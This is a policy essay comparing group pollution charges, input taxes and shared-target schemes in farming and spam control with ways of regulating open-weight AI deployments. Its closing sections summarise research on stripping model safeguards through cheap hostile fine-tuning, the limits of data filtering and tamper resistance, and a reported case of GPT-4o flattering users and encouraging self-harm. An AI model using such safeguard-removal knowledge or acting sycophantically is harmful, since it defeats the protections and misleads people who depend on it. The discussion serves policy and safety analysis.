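| Share of choices at the best level | 79% | 60% | 85% |
| Loss to a lone cooperator | 22.5% | 32% | 10% |

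The last row compares the earnings of someone who cooperates alone with their earnings if everyone acted selfishly. Sarr and colleagues argue that people in larger groups are more afraid of being the one who pays for everyone else's pollution. The third column fits that explanation, since the lone cooperator loses less and more people cooperate. But the difference between the two kinds of larger group was only marginally significant. The lower-damage groups also had an easier task, because they had to cut from 20 to 13 instead of from 19 to 8.

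In a group of 1,000, Sarr and colleagues' formula would charge each member 0.052 per unit. A person who cut from 20 units to 8 would give up 336 points of profit and save about 0.6 points in charges. If nobody else cut, that person would earn 44% less than by not cutting either. The divided charge would therefore have almost no effect on anyone who didn't expect most others to cooperate.

The full charge doesn't have this problem in theory, but these experiments don't show whether it would work among thousands of people. Their groups had two to eight members. In Strasbourg, the participants came to the same laboratory, received a table of payoffs, answered questions to check that they understood the rules, and stayed for about an hour and a half. The experimenters knew who was in each group and deducted every charge from the participants' payments. Thousands of strangers might not know that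 they belonged to a group or what the other members were doing. Sarr and colleagues warn against directly comparing group sizes inside and outside the laboratory, and expect the divided charge to suit small watersheds or strong professional organisations.

### The selenium programme in California

Selenium, which is toxic in high concentrations, occurs naturally in the soil of California's San Joaquin Valley. Irrigation water washes it into drains under the fields. In 1983 scientists traced deformed bird embryos at the valley's Kesterson Reservoir to selenium in farm drainage. That drainage came from farms outside the Grassland area, but the discovery drew attention to Grassland because its own drainage passed through a wetland on its way to the San Joaquin River.

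According to EPA's *Water Quality Trading Case Study*, seven irrigation and drainage districts asked to send their water around the wetland through the San Luis Drain, a federally owned channel. In return, they accepted a regional selenium cap that fell over time. If their combined selenium exceeded the cap, they would owe fees that rose each year. If it exceeded the cap by more than 20%, all seven would lose access to the drain.

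The fees worked more like a series of fixed fines than a charge per pound. *Designing a Nonpoint Source Selenium Load Trading Program* (Austin 2001) gives the figures for 1999, when the annual cap was 6,327 pounds. Any excess up to 5% would have cost $63,000, and an excess between 5% and 10% would have cost $92,000. An excess of seven pounds would therefore have cost $9,000 a pound, while one just short of the 20% limit would have cost $119 a pound. Austin, who directed the project that designed the trading rules, doubted that the districts would exploit the falling price per pound, because they valued their reputation and feared losing the drain.

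At first, the districts shared the fees regardless of how much each had discharged. They exceeded the cap in six months of the first year and owed $60,500. The second year had the heaviest rain in 50 years of records, and they exceeded the annual cap by 37%. Under the 20% rule, the drain should have closed, but the agreement made an exception for events that nobody could foresee or control. The government kept the drain open, waived the fees for February to June and charged only $3,400. This was reasonable, since rain washes out selenium even when farmers hardly irrigate, but it also meant that the districts could expect leniency in a very wet year.

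In 1998 the districts divided the cap among themselves and let one another trade shares. Under their first penalty rule, a careless district could rely on careful ones, because a district that exceeded its share paid only if the whole region exceeded the cap, and a district that stayed below its share gained nothing. The districts later added rebates for those that stayed below their shares, which Austin dates to the rules for 1999 and EPA to 2000. The 1999 rebate was about $120 per pound below the annual share.

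The districts made 39 trades under nine agreements, for a total of $14,320. Most took an hour or less to negotiate, often at a monthly meeting that all the districts attended. They could trade once they knew how much each had discharged. Trading stopped after 2000 because the region no longer exceeded its cap.

All this depended on measuring each district's discharge. The districts sampled the water and measured its flow at 62 sumps, where pumps lifted drainage water out of the ground. The seven districts were therefore metered, much like factories, so the programme was not a pure nonpoint case. The farms inside them were still nonpoint sources because several could share a sump. To influence individual farmers, districts charged more per unit of water as use increased, ran workshops and offered cheap loans for better irrigation equipment.

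The amount of selenium leaving the area fell by 99% between the water years 1995 and 2021 (a water year runs from October to September). EPA says it is unknown how much of the early fall came from the programme and how much from water-saving measures farmers adopted because of drought. Austin thought the drought of 1987 to 1992 was perhaps the strongest influence, because it taught farmers to irrigate more carefully.

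Comparing years with similar weather helps separate these causes. Selenium discharge in 1999 was 49% lower than in 1996, when rainfall and irrigation supplies were similar. In 1998, a very wet year, it was 24% lower than in 1995, which was also wet. Rain is therefore unlikely to explain the early decline, and the drought had ended years before. But these comparisons can't separate the effect of the cap and its penalties from the effects of the loans, the water prices and the new equipment. The trades can't have contributed much, because they transferred only 128 pounds of annual allowance, about 2% of the cap for 1999.

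### The phosphorus programme in the Everglades

The Everglades Agricultural Area is a much larger region of sugar cane and vegetable farms south of Lake Okeechobee in Florida. Its runoff carries phosphorus into the Everglades wetlands. State permits require farmers to follow best management practices, and the state has built treatment wetlands downstream. As a group, the farmers must also release at least 25% less phosphorus than they would have before the programme, adjusted for rainfall.

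From 1994 to 2013, a tax gave farmers a reason to cut phosphorus by more than 25%. Florida law set the tax per acre and reduced it for everyone when the region as a whole cut more than that. In the final years, the tax was $35 an acre, and each percentage point above 25% earned a credit of $0.65 an acre. If the region cut phosphorus by 35%, farmers earned ten credits and paid $28.50 an acre. The tax could not fall below $24.89, so credits stopped reducing it once the cut reached about 41%. Farmers could save unused credits for later years, but the state cancelled any that remained after 2013.

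Like the divided charge, the credit gave an individual farm very little reason to act. The law's revenue figures imply that the tax covered about 497,000 acres. If a farm with 1% of that land (nearly 5,000 acres) and 1% of the phosphorus cut its own runoff by a further 10%, the regional total would fall by 0.1 percentage points, which would be worth about $325 a year to the farm. But the state rounded the regional figure to a whole percentage point, so the farm would usually have received nothing.

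Farmers who could measure the runoff from their own land and prove a large enough cut there paid only the minimum tax, whatever the region's overall result. The required cut rose from 30% in the 1990s to 45% by 2006.

The South Florida Water Management District reported in August 2026 that the region had cut phosphorus by 65% in water year 2026. The tax credit can't have caused this cut, because it had ended more than a decade earlier. Since 2014 farmers have paid a flat tax of $25 an acre, which falls to $20 in 2027. In 1996, the first full year of the programme, the cut was 68%, according to WLRN's *Environmentalists Call For Reduction Of Phosphorus Released South Of Lake Okeechobee*. The tax was already at its minimum then, so farmers could only save credits for later. Similar results with and without the credit suggest that the required practices caused most of the reduction.

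The large cuts also suggest the target may have been too easy. Melodie Naja, then chief scientist of the Everglades Foundation, argued in 2016 that the target hid differences between farms. "The bad neighbors are counting on the good neighbors," she told WLRN, and she recommended holding each farm to account for its own phosphorus. The region had just had its wettest year since 1932 and had cut phosphorus by only 27%. If the target had been 40%, every farm would have shared in the failure, including those that had done well.

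Florida's law deals with this problem more directly in the nearby C-139 Basin. If the basin stays within its phosphorus limit, the law counts every landowner as compliant. If it doesn't, the state decides who must act based on each landowner's share of the phosphorus. This saves the state from having to assess individual landowners unless the basin exceeds its limit.

### What the two farm programmes had in common

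| | Grassland | Everglades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Seven districts that met every month | Landowners with permits, listed on a tax roll |
| Where pollution leaves | One drain | Known discharge points |
| Measurement | Selenium and water flow at the outlet and at 62 sumps | Phosphorus, against a rainfall-adjusted baseline set in law |
| Threat | Rising fees and loss of the drain | Enforceable permits and a tax secured against the land |

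In both places, the regulator knew who belonged to the group, and members couldn't easily leave it. A Grassland district without the drain would have had nowhere suitable to send its water, and a Florida farmer who refused to pay the tax risked losing land. The Grassland programme kept its group small by making districts the members and leaving each district to deal with its own farmers. The seven district managers met every month and could settle disputes and make trades in a way that hundreds of separate farmers could not.

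People also had reason to trust the measurements, because Florida wrote its method of adjusting for rain into law. The Grassland agreement had no such formula, and its oversight committee had to decide after the storms how much to forgive. This left districts unsure whether they would owe fees, so they made hardly any trades in 1998.

Both programmes could measure smaller units when they needed to, districts in Grassland and single farms in Florida. Neither tested a group incentive on people nobody could monitor individually.

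## Could people who run AI models be charged or rewarded as a group?

A charge on total harm would almost certainly fail for anonymous people who run open-weight models, because no government could list them all or collect from most of them. It has a better chance with small groups of firms that know one another and have something to lose. The applications to AI in this section are inferred from farm policy and efforts to reduce spam.

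### Why the charge fails for individual deployers

The ten-farm scheme relied on a list of members, the power to collect from them, a measure of their combined harm, and each member's belief that their own conduct affected that measure. None of these conditions holds for individual deployers. Downloading a model doesn't put anyone on a register, and the person who downloads it can pass copies to others. A government can't bill people it can't identify, and it has little power over people in other countries. No current measure separates the harm from private open-weight deployments from other AI harm. And a hobbyist who adds a filter to one model has no reason to expect national fraud figures to change.

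National borders alone would greatly weaken the charge. If people in one country caused 5% of a harm, and a charge there led them to cut it by 60%, the worldwide total would fall by only 3%.

Suppose a government imposes the charge anyway, and each deployer expects a 2% chance of receiving a bill. In the farm example, a farm that releases *e* units earns 20*e* − *e*² thousand dollars, and a charge of 12 thousand dollars per unit cuts its releases from 10 units to 4. For a deployer with the same earnings, a 2% chance of paying 12 has the same effect as a charge of 0.24. Solving 20 − 2*e* = 0.24 gives *e* = 9.88, so the deployer releases only slightly less than the 10 units it would release with no charge.

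To restore the incentive, the government would have to charge 12 / 0.02 = 600 per unit. If the total exceeded its target by one unit, everyone the government found would owe 600, which is more than nine times the 64 that a careful deployer earns and more than most could pay. If nobody can pay more than 100, the expected penalty is at most 2, while a deployer gains 36 by going from 4 units back to 10. Other people's conduct could also ruin a clinic that uses a model to summarise its notes, so the clinic might stop using the model.

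In practice, deployers who don't hide would be the most likely to be billed. Suppose 200 of 10,000 deployers are registered companies and the government can't trace the other 9,800. A charge of $12,000 per unit brings the companies down to 4 units each, which lowers the total from 100,000 to 98,800. If the target is 40,000, the total if everyone complied, each company would owe about $706 million. The government could raise the target to 98,800, and the companies would owe nothing at first. But if the number of anonymous deployers then grew by 1%, each company would owe almost $12 million, against earnings of $64,000. Companies would have good reason to close or become untraceable.

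### Scattered computers and a few internet providers

Spam is a useful precedent because most of it came from scattered machines whose owners meant no harm. Criminals infected home and office computers and controlled them remotely in networks called botnets. The owners often didn't know their computers were infected, and campaigns to educate them didn't solve the problem.

Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, studied a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had ever published or used. Between 2005 and 2008, machines at 138 million internet addresses connected to it. Ten internet providers accounted for about 30% of those addresses and 50 for more than half, out of somewhere between 4,000 and 100,000 providers worldwide. Internet addresses don't give an exact count of computers, since several machines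 can share one address and one machine can use several over time, but the researchers found the same patterns when they used daily averages or the volume of spam instead.

The infected computers were scattered, but most of their owners bought internet access from a few large companies. All of a customer's traffic passes through the provider, which can contact the customer or cut off the connection. Outsiders can also look up which provider an IP address belongs to, so they can measure the spam from each provider's network without the provider's help.

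Providers could also have improved a great deal. Providers of similar size typically differed a hundredfold in the number of infected machines on their networks. One provider with over four million customers contacted about 1,000 of them a month, though even a 1% infection rate would have meant 40,000 infected machines.

A private AI deployment doesn't depend on an internet provider in the same way. The model can run offline, and when its owner emails a scam letter, the internet provider carries the message without knowing that a model wrote it. Model hosts and cloud firms are the closest equivalent to internet providers, but neither can see a model running on a home computer. Van Eeten and colleagues also warned that their finding doesn't apply to every online crime, because some criminals seek out the few providers that tolerate them.

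### What happened when Dutch providers cooperated

Dutch internet providers agreed to clean up infected computers together. The regulator OPTA initiated the agreement and took part in the negotiations but didn't sign it, according to Dark Reading's *Dutch ISPs Sign Anti-Botnet Treaty*. Nine providers and two other organisations later set up AbuseHUB, which collects reports of infected machines and passes them to the member responsible for those machines. Its members served more than 90% of the Dutch broadband market.

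Van Eeten, Lone and colleagues (2016) found mixed results in *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation*. Dutch providers ranked among the cleanest in a comparison of 60 countries, and AbuseHUB's members received much better data than before. But the Netherlands had ranked about as high before AbuseHUB began, and clean-up had also started to speed up slightly before the launch, so the evaluation couldn't establish that AbuseHUB had made clean-up faster.

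Meanwhile, the share of Dutch infections on non-members' networks rose from about 20% in 2010 to 39%. Van Eeten and colleagues concluded that members had improved faster. If non-members' infections had stayed constant, members would have cut theirs by about 61%. The evaluation recommended that the government press the remaining providers to join, so they couldn't benefit from the sector's better reputation without doing the work. It also suggested publishing figures on abuse so customers could tell careful providers from lax ones.

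### Publishing a ranking of spammers

*Cybersecurity Policies Design and Evaluation* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2015) reports a field experiment on whether publicity of this kind works. The researchers randomly divided 7,919 American organisations into three equal groups. They left the first group alone. They emailed each organisation in the second a private report listing the spam leaving its network, the internet addresses responsible and its rank within its industry. The third group received similar reports, with a warning that anyone could look up the results on a public website. The researchers sent the emails in January and March 2014 and compared spam in the six months before and after the experiment began.

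On average, neither kind of report had a statistically significant effect. But among the quarter of organisations that had sent the most spam, those with public reports sent about 25% less than similar organisations in the untreated group. (The paper's text describes them as sending "only about 30%" of the spam, which doesn't match its own estimates.) Brooks's *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, a university article on the version later published in a journal, puts the reduction at a third and reports that private emails had no effect. In the conference paper's results, though, private emails seem to have reduced spam from the worst offenders by about 15% in the two months that directly followed a mailing, but the effect was small and uncertain over the full six months.

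The website had only 2,370 visitors. Most arrived through direct links, which He and colleagues attributed to their own emails. Organisations may therefore have responded more to the prospect of publicity than to any audience the site had. A government ranking that newspapers covered might have a larger effect.

The experiment differs from a group charge because the researchers measured each organisation separately and never penalised one for another's spam. The experiment supports publishing results for organisations that have a name and a reputation, but a scammer with an anonymous account has neither.

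A later experiment on more than 1,200 companies in Asia suggests another limit. According to the UBC Sauder School of Business, companies were more likely to deal with spam from their own infected computers than with phishing sites (fake websites that steal passwords) on their servers. Most companies with phishing sites were hosting providers, so the sites probably belonged to customers and mainly hurt outsiders. A firm that runs open models for paying customers is in a similar position when a customer uses them to write scam letters.

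### Smaller groups that a regulator could identify

The table gives four possible groups, with a gauge and a threat for each.

| Group | Gauge | Threat if the group misses its target | Likely way out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms that run open models for customers | Share of test requests for scams or malware that the services fulfil | Compulsory audits for every firm | Move abroad, or lose customers to private machines |
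| Users of one model host | Downloads of models without safeguards | Identity checks for every download | Use another host or share files directly |
| Companies in one regulated trade, such as law firms | Serious AI errors in a random sample of client files | Compulsory human review of all AI work | Conceal the use of AI |
| Developers of widely copied base models | Share of models found in criminal cases that descend from theirs | Compulsory tests before each release | Release from another country, or stop publishing weights |

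Users of a model host would be the hardest group to manage, because anyone can join and a person who loses an account can open another. Firms that run models for customers are easy to identify, so a regulator could send test requests to each one and penalise only those that failed, which leaves little reason to charge them as a group.

Few developers make base models, and holding them to a shared target could indirectly affect people whom regulators can't find. But developers can't recall files that others have already downloaded, so a penalty for harm from an old model would come too late to change it, though it might make them more careful with the next one.

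Group charges or rewards look most promising in a regulated trade such as law. Law firms need licences, a professional body can already discipline them, and most of their AI errors probably result from carelessness. Checking the group first could also save money. Suppose auditing one firm's use of AI costs $10,000, so auditing all 500 firms in a region costs $5 million a year. The regulator could instead spend $200,000 a year checking a random sample of files from the whole region, and audit every firm only when the sample misses the target. If that happens one year in five, the average cost is $1.2 million a year. Florida does something similar in the C-139 Basin, where it examines individual landowners only after the basin exceeds its phosphorus limit.

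### When a group can discipline its own members

A shared target works better if members can put pressure on one another. Kotchen and Segerson argued in *On the use of group performance and rights for environmental protection* (2019) that success depends on both the outside penalty or reward and how the group runs itself. They added in *The Use of Group-Level Approaches to Environmental and Natural Resource Policy* (2020) that when members must coordinate, the group needs a way to enforce that coordination or the ability to create one.

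In fishing, for example, regulators may limit the fish or turtles that a whole fleet catches by accident, and typically close the fishery once the fleet reaches the limit. Segerson cites research on a North Pacific fishery where vessel owners had stronger incentives to avoid accidental catch when regulators divided the limit among cooperatives. She also cites evidence that large groups can keep cooperating if they start small, succeed and then grow. An AI programme could likewise begin with a dozen law firms instead of every business that uses a model.

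Members of a professional body can inspect one another's work, and a lawyer who is expelled loses their livelihood. People who share modified models online may know one another only by username. They can shame someone or remove a file, but they can't stop that person from using a copy at home.

### Threatening an industry with regulation

A government could also give AI developers a shared target and threaten to regulate them all if they miss it. Segerson reports that such a threat can succeed even when some firms do nothing, because the others may find it worthwhile to meet the target without them.

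In an invented example, six developers of open models face a rule that would cost each of them $30 million a year. The government will drop the rule if at least four of them adopt a safeguard that costs $20 million a year. Once four have agreed, none of the four wants to withdraw, because withdrawing would save $20 million but bring in the $30 million rule. The industry spends $80 million instead of $180 million, though the two firms that pay nothing gain the most. But if no firm has adopted the safeguard, none has a reason to go first, because one adopter isn't enough to stop the rule.

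Requiring all six to adopt it would prevent free-riding but let any one developer ruin the agreement. A developer abroad, such as the Chinese company behind the widely copied Qwen models, might not fear the rule. Faivre and Cen raise a similar concern that taxes on data centres could lead AI companies to move their computing to places with lower taxes. Moving the release of an open model would be even easier, because the developer only has to upload a file from somewhere else.

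Segerson found that some industry-wide programmes in other industries had worked, but that firms also took advantage of others' efforts. She considered cooperation more likely when a strong trade association could monitor and punish its members. The threat must also concern something the industry can control. Developers could all agree to test new models before release, but a target for national fraud losses would hold them responsible for fraud committed without AI.

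### Paying groups for good results

Unlike charges, rewards make people want to register. But a swindler could collect the reward while still committing fraud, and one person could register a hundred fake deployments.

Rewards also become expensive in large groups. To match the incentive in the farm example, a government would have to pay 12 to each of 10,000 members, or 120,000 in total, for a reduction worth 12. If it split the 12 among them instead, each member would have almost no reason to act, as with a divided charge.

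A single payment to an organised group is more practical. *Incentivizing teamwork to promote sustainability* (Segerson, 2025) reviews programmes that pay villages to protect forests or grazing land, often leaving each village to decide how to use the money. These programmes generally encouraged conservation, especially where local government was strong. An equivalent for AI might be a grant to a professional body for shared testing tools, paid only if errors in its members' files declined. Segerson gives sharing information and developing cleaner products as examples of work firms could do together.

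### Is it fair to charge people for what others do?

A hospital that runs an open model to translate patient records has no influence over a stranger who uses the same model for blackmail, whereas a farmer can at least talk to the neighbours about their runoff. Charging the hospital and the stranger for the total harm would punish the hospital for something it didn't do and couldn't prevent.

The best answer is to let careful members avoid the group penalty by proving their own good conduct. Florida let farmers pay the minimum tax, whatever the region's result, if they measured a large enough cut in pollution on their own land. Careful members would then risk only the cost of providing proof. The case for a group penalty is even stronger if members join voluntarily in return for a benefit, as the Grassland districts did when they accepted a selenium cap in exchange for use of the drain.

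This answer works for a law firm that can show an auditor a sample of its files. It works less well for people who run a model at home to keep their questions private. They would have to give up that privacy to prove their innocence, while a swindler who never registered would owe nothing.

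## Can regulators control what goes into a deployment?

A regulator who can't measure the runoff from a field can still measure the fertiliser applied to it and tax or limit its use. The Netherlands and Denmark both reduced nitrogen pollution with such rules, although the Dutch scheme lasted only eight years and Denmark later loosened its limits. Published AI models are harder to control than fertiliser because copies are free and permanent, so regulators and developers have the most influence before a model's release.

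### Taxing fertiliser instead of runoff

In a 1982 theoretical analysis, Griffin and Bromley compared four policies: a tax or a legal limit on each farm's estimated runoff, and a tax or a legal limit on inputs such as fertiliser. According to Smith and Tomasi's *Multiple Agents, and Agricultural Nonpoint-Source Water Pollution Control Policies*, all four can reach a pollution target at the lowest possible cost, provided the regulator knows every farm's profits, can observe its inputs, and spends nothing on administration.

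The right tax on each unit of a farm's fertiliser is the damage done by a unit of runoff, multiplied by the share of the fertiliser that runs off. If each unit of runoff does $10 of damage, a farm on a steep slope that loses half its fertiliser should pay $5 per unit of fertiliser, and a farm on flat ground that loses a tenth should pay $1. A uniform tax of $3 would be too low for the first farm and too high for the second.

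To see what the mistake costs, suppose a farm that uses *f* units of fertiliser earns 10*f* − *f*²/2 before tax. It uses 10 units if there is no tax, and one unit less for every 1 of tax per unit.

| | No tax | Taxes of 5 and 1 | Tax of 3 on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fertiliser on farm A | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Fertiliser on farm B | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Total runoff | 6 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Farms' earnings before tax | 100 | 87 | 91 |
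| Damage | 60 | 34 | 42 |
| Earnings minus damage | 40 | 53 | 49 |

A uniform tax and separate rates for each farm both cut fertiliser use from 20 units to 14, but the uniform tax leaves more of it on farm A, the steep one. The uniform tax still gives society 9 of the possible 13 in benefits. Separate rates would do better in theory, but farm B could buy fertiliser at its lower tax rate and resell it to farm A.

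Regulators know less about farmers' costs than farmers do, and neither can predict the weather. Shortle and Dunn (1986), in *The Relative Efficiency of Agricultural Source Water Pollution Control Policies*, concluded that under these conditions, well-designed incentives for farm practices should generally outperform the other three policies. Smith and Tomasi disputed part of this ranking, showing that a tax on estimated runoff can work equally well if the regulator designs it around farmers' likely responses. They had earlier found that simple limits can beat input taxes when raising the tax costs the economy enough.

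The loss from a uniform rule may be small in practice. Helfand and House (1995), in *Regulating Nonpoint-Source Pollution Under Heterogeneous Conditions*, studied lettuce grown on two soils in California's Salinas Valley and found that uniform taxes and limits might cost little more than the ideal policy. Taxes were more efficient than limits, but farmers kept higher profits under limits. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service also judged incentives based on inputs and technology the most practical for policy, though imperfect.

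### Taxing the wrong input

Regulators also have to choose which input to tax, and the obvious one is not always the best. In the Salinas Valley, nitrate pollution depends on how much farmers irrigate as well as how much fertiliser they use. Larson, Helfand and House, in *Second-Best Tax Policies to Reduce Nonpoint Source Pollution*, used a crop simulation to compare ways of cutting this pollution by 20%. Taxing water and nitrogen together at the best rates cost society $9.20 a hectare. Taxing only water cost $9.49, while taxing only nitrogen cost $25.59. Under a different assumption about how lettuce responds to water and nitrogen, the costs were $1.58, $1.61 and $445.94.

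A tax on one input can increase pollution if farmers replace it with an input that pollutes more. Suppose a farmer uses 100 kilograms of bought nitrogen, and 20% of it, or 20 kilograms, escapes. After a tax, the farmer buys only 60 kilograms but adds 30 kilograms from manure, of which 40% escapes. Total use falls to 90 kilograms, but the amount that escapes rises to 24 kilograms.

Regulators also cannot see some inputs. Braden and Segerson discuss pesticides in *The Management of Nonpoint-Source Pollution* (1991), a collection of workshop papers from the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists. A regulator can find out how much pesticide a farmer buys, but not how carefully the farmer mixes it or how close to a stream they spray it. In their model, making farmers partly liable for damage always improves on a tax on the visible input alone. But adding the tax where farmers are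 already liable can do harm, because farmers may switch to an untaxed input.

### The Dutch tax on lost nutrients

The Dutch government rejected a fertiliser tax because farmers could have avoided it by using manure. *The Dutch Approach to the Implementation of the Nitrate Directive* (Wright and Mallia, 2008) describes the alternative, a system of nutrient accounts called MINAS, which began in 1998. Each farm recorded the nitrogen and phosphorus entering in feed, fertiliser, manure and livestock, and the amounts leaving in crops, animal products and manure. The government assumed that the difference had escaped into the environment and taxed any loss above an allowance per hectare. In 1998, an arable farm of 50 hectares could lose 8,750 kilograms of nitrogen without paying. If it lost 10,000, it owed €0.68 on each of the extra 1,250 kilograms, or €850.

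The nitrogen surplus on Dutch farmland had hardly changed for years before MINAS. *Mineral surplus in agriculture drops sharply* (Olsthoorn and Fong, 2005) reports that by 2002 the surplus was 34% lower than in 1997. The phosphorus surplus fell by 35%, though it had been declining since the late 1980s. RIVM's official evaluation, *Mineralen beter geregeld* (2004), found that nitrate in groundwater had also fallen substantially but remained above the European limit of 50 milligrams a litre on the soils that leak the most nitrate. Phosphorus kept building up in the soil, and the amount reaching ditches and streams didn't fall. A separate cap on animal numbers, which RIVM considered very effective, accounts for some of the improvement.

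MINAS depended on measuring manure accurately, which is hard to do. When researchers sent the same mixed sample of pig manure to nine laboratories, the results varied by up to 26%. A typical farm that fattened 1,000 pigs had only 5.2 hectares of land, so its allowance was too small to cover such errors. In 2002 the government raised the phosphorus tax to €20.60 a kilogram. If a farm shipped out 2,000 kilograms of phosphorus in manure and the laboratory reading was 10% too low, the farm could owe an extra €4,120 before any allowance.

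Wright and Mallia report that the errors affected about half of Dutch pig producers and led to unjustified bills of up to €70,000. Farmers went to court, refused to pay and exploited loopholes. The tax office received more than 11,000 objections and appeals about MINAS in 2002. The next year, the European Court of Justice ruled that the Netherlands had broken EU law, which required a limit on how much manure farmers spread rather than a charge on what they later lost. In 2006 the government replaced MINAS with limits on manure and fertiliser use. The Dutch environmental assessment agency, PBL, found in its *Evaluation of the Manure and Fertilisers Act 2016* (2017) that environmental quality had improved further since then.

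### The Danish limit on nitrogen

Denmark first tried advice, and in the 1980s the farmers' advisory service promoted the slogan "manure is as good as gold". The campaign had little or no effect on pollution, according to *Impact of Danish Livestock and Manure Management Regulations on Nitrogen Pollution* (2021). From 1993 the government gave each farm a nitrogen quota that covered both fertiliser and manure. Under the 2020 rules, for example, 100 kilograms of nitrogen in pig slurry used up 80 kilograms of the quota. Danish farmers therefore couldn't avoid the limit by switching to manure, which is how Dutch farmers could have avoided a fertiliser tax.

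From 1998 the government set the quotas 10–20% below the amount that would have earned farmers the most. Nitrate leaching from fields fell by 45%, but this was the combined result of all Denmark's rules, so the effect of the quotas alone is unknown. The other rules stopped most autumn manure spreading and required farmers to sow "catch crops" that take up leftover nitrogen.

The quotas that brought the improvement also left farmers with poorer crops. Preusse writes in *N fertiliser application* that wheat with more than 9% protein became "out of the question". CPH Post's *More fertiliser heading to Denmark's fields* cited an estimated loss of more than 2 billion kroner a year and reported that farmers had to import extra soya to make up for the missing protein. In 2016, after strong opposition from farmers, the government raised the quotas to the most profitable level, which allowed 25% more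 fertiliser, and relied more on catch crops. Farming organisations had also pledged to cut nitrogen voluntarily, but CPH Post's *Danish agriculture woefully behind on green pledges* (2019) reported that they had delivered less than 1% of the cut expected for 2018.

Both countries could keep changing their rules because farmers needed fresh nutrients every year. But a new limit on AI models wouldn't affect models that people had already downloaded.

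### The four inputs to an AI deployment

A deployment needs computing power and a base model, which a developer made from training data. It may also need fine-tuning data. The judgements in the table are inferences.

| Input | Can a regulator count it? | Can anyone withhold it? | Can a deployer replace it? | Can people copy it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Downloads, but not later copies | Only before release | Yes, with another open model | Without limit |
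| Training data | Only with the developer's help | The developer can leave it out | Partly, by supplying the missing text later | Without limit |
| Fine-tuning data | No | Hardly, since a few dozen examples can be enough | Yes, people can write new examples | Without limit |
| Computing power | Large clusters, but not home computers | Partly, through controls on advanced chips | Partly, with more of the older chips | No |

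A tax on base models would have the same fault as the uniform fertiliser tax, but much worse. Suppose 10,000 people download a model and ten of them use it for fraud, each causing $100,000 of harm. The average harm is $100 per download. A tax of $100 would take $999,000 from the 9,990 harmless users and wouldn't deter the fraudsters, who could each pay it once and then send any number of messages. They could also avoid the tax by getting a copy from a friend.

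Computing power is the only physical input on the list, so it is the most like fertiliser. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes building controls into AI chips that could log training runs or restrict large unapproved jobs. But chips last for years, and those already in use lack such controls. Smugglers also evade export limits. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months.

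Regulators could perfectly control large clusters and still miss the most dangerous small jobs. Gomes cites research by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, using less than $0.20 of computing, undermined a model's safety training. The same attack worked on a closed model that customers could fine-tune through its developer's servers, but there the developer can inspect the examples and refuse the job.

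### Removing dangerous material before training

Developers can also make the model itself less dangerous, for example by removing certain material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe work by O'Brien and colleagues (2025), who filtered out text related to biological threats. The multi-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training and greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject. The models also resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning intended to restore that knowledge, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. However, the filter also discarded many harmless documents.

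By contrast, Wallace and colleagues (2025) found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Casper and colleagues suggest that success may depend on how the filtering is done. It is hard to tell which details matter, because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering.

Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow scientific topics, or for general tendencies such as producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. Hacking is a difficult case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Filtering would probably do almost nothing to prevent fraud, since writing a scam letter takes no specialist knowledge.

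A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their model could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included the relevant textbook or paper. A deployer could connect the model to a search engine to look for such texts. Human experts search more effectively than novices, so a model that lacks this knowledge might also search badly. However, Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

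### Training a model to resist changes

Another approach is to train the finished model so that harmful fine-tuning doesn't work. Researchers have tried making it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, training it against simulated attacks, and teaching it false information about dangerous procedures. The false information doesn't reliably carry over to new questions.

Ordinary safety training and unlearning have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Researchers proposing stronger defences often report that these withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. But when other teams attacked such defences, the most durable ones Casper and colleagues could find lasted several hundred steps. Models that resist for longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency.

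More steps may not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although suitable training data might be harder to get. The cost also matters less once someone publishes the modified model. If one person spends $50 removing a model's safeguards and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is half a cent per download. A defence that made the attack a hundred times more expensive would raise that to 50 cents. Such a defence might stop an unskilled person working alone, but not people who download a model that someone else has modified.

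Tamper resistance could in principle cover more kinds of harm than filtering, because developers can train a model to refuse requests for threats or scam letters as well as for weapons. But it wouldn't stop a scammer who asks for an innocent-looking letter.

### Testing and releasing in stages

Testing an open-weight model only in its original form can understate its risks, just as measuring runoff on a flat field in a dry year can understate pollution. Someone will fine-tune the model, so a useful test has to include the kinds of changes that users will make. Among the leading open-weight models that Casper and colleagues examined, gpt-oss was the only one whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

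Such tests can't cover every way of modifying a model. A tester must choose the training examples, the number of steps and the size of each adjustment, and a model that survives one combination may fail under another. Most published tests also cover only fine-tuning, although merging two models or storing the weights less precisely can weaken safeguards too. Testing can still support a decision to delay or cancel a release, and it can be used for any harm that testers think to look for, including hacking, where filtering is most difficult.

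Developers can learn more about a model by releasing it in stages. They might give it first to a small group of testers, then offer it to the public through their own servers, and publish the weights only after studying how people use it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

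Researchers have also studied giving users only part of a model. In a "split deployment", some layers run on the user's machine and the rest run on the developer's server. This slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. A developer could instead publish encrypted weights and let no one else encrypt users' prompts. Current encryption methods can only handle models with tens of millions of parameters, tens of thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.

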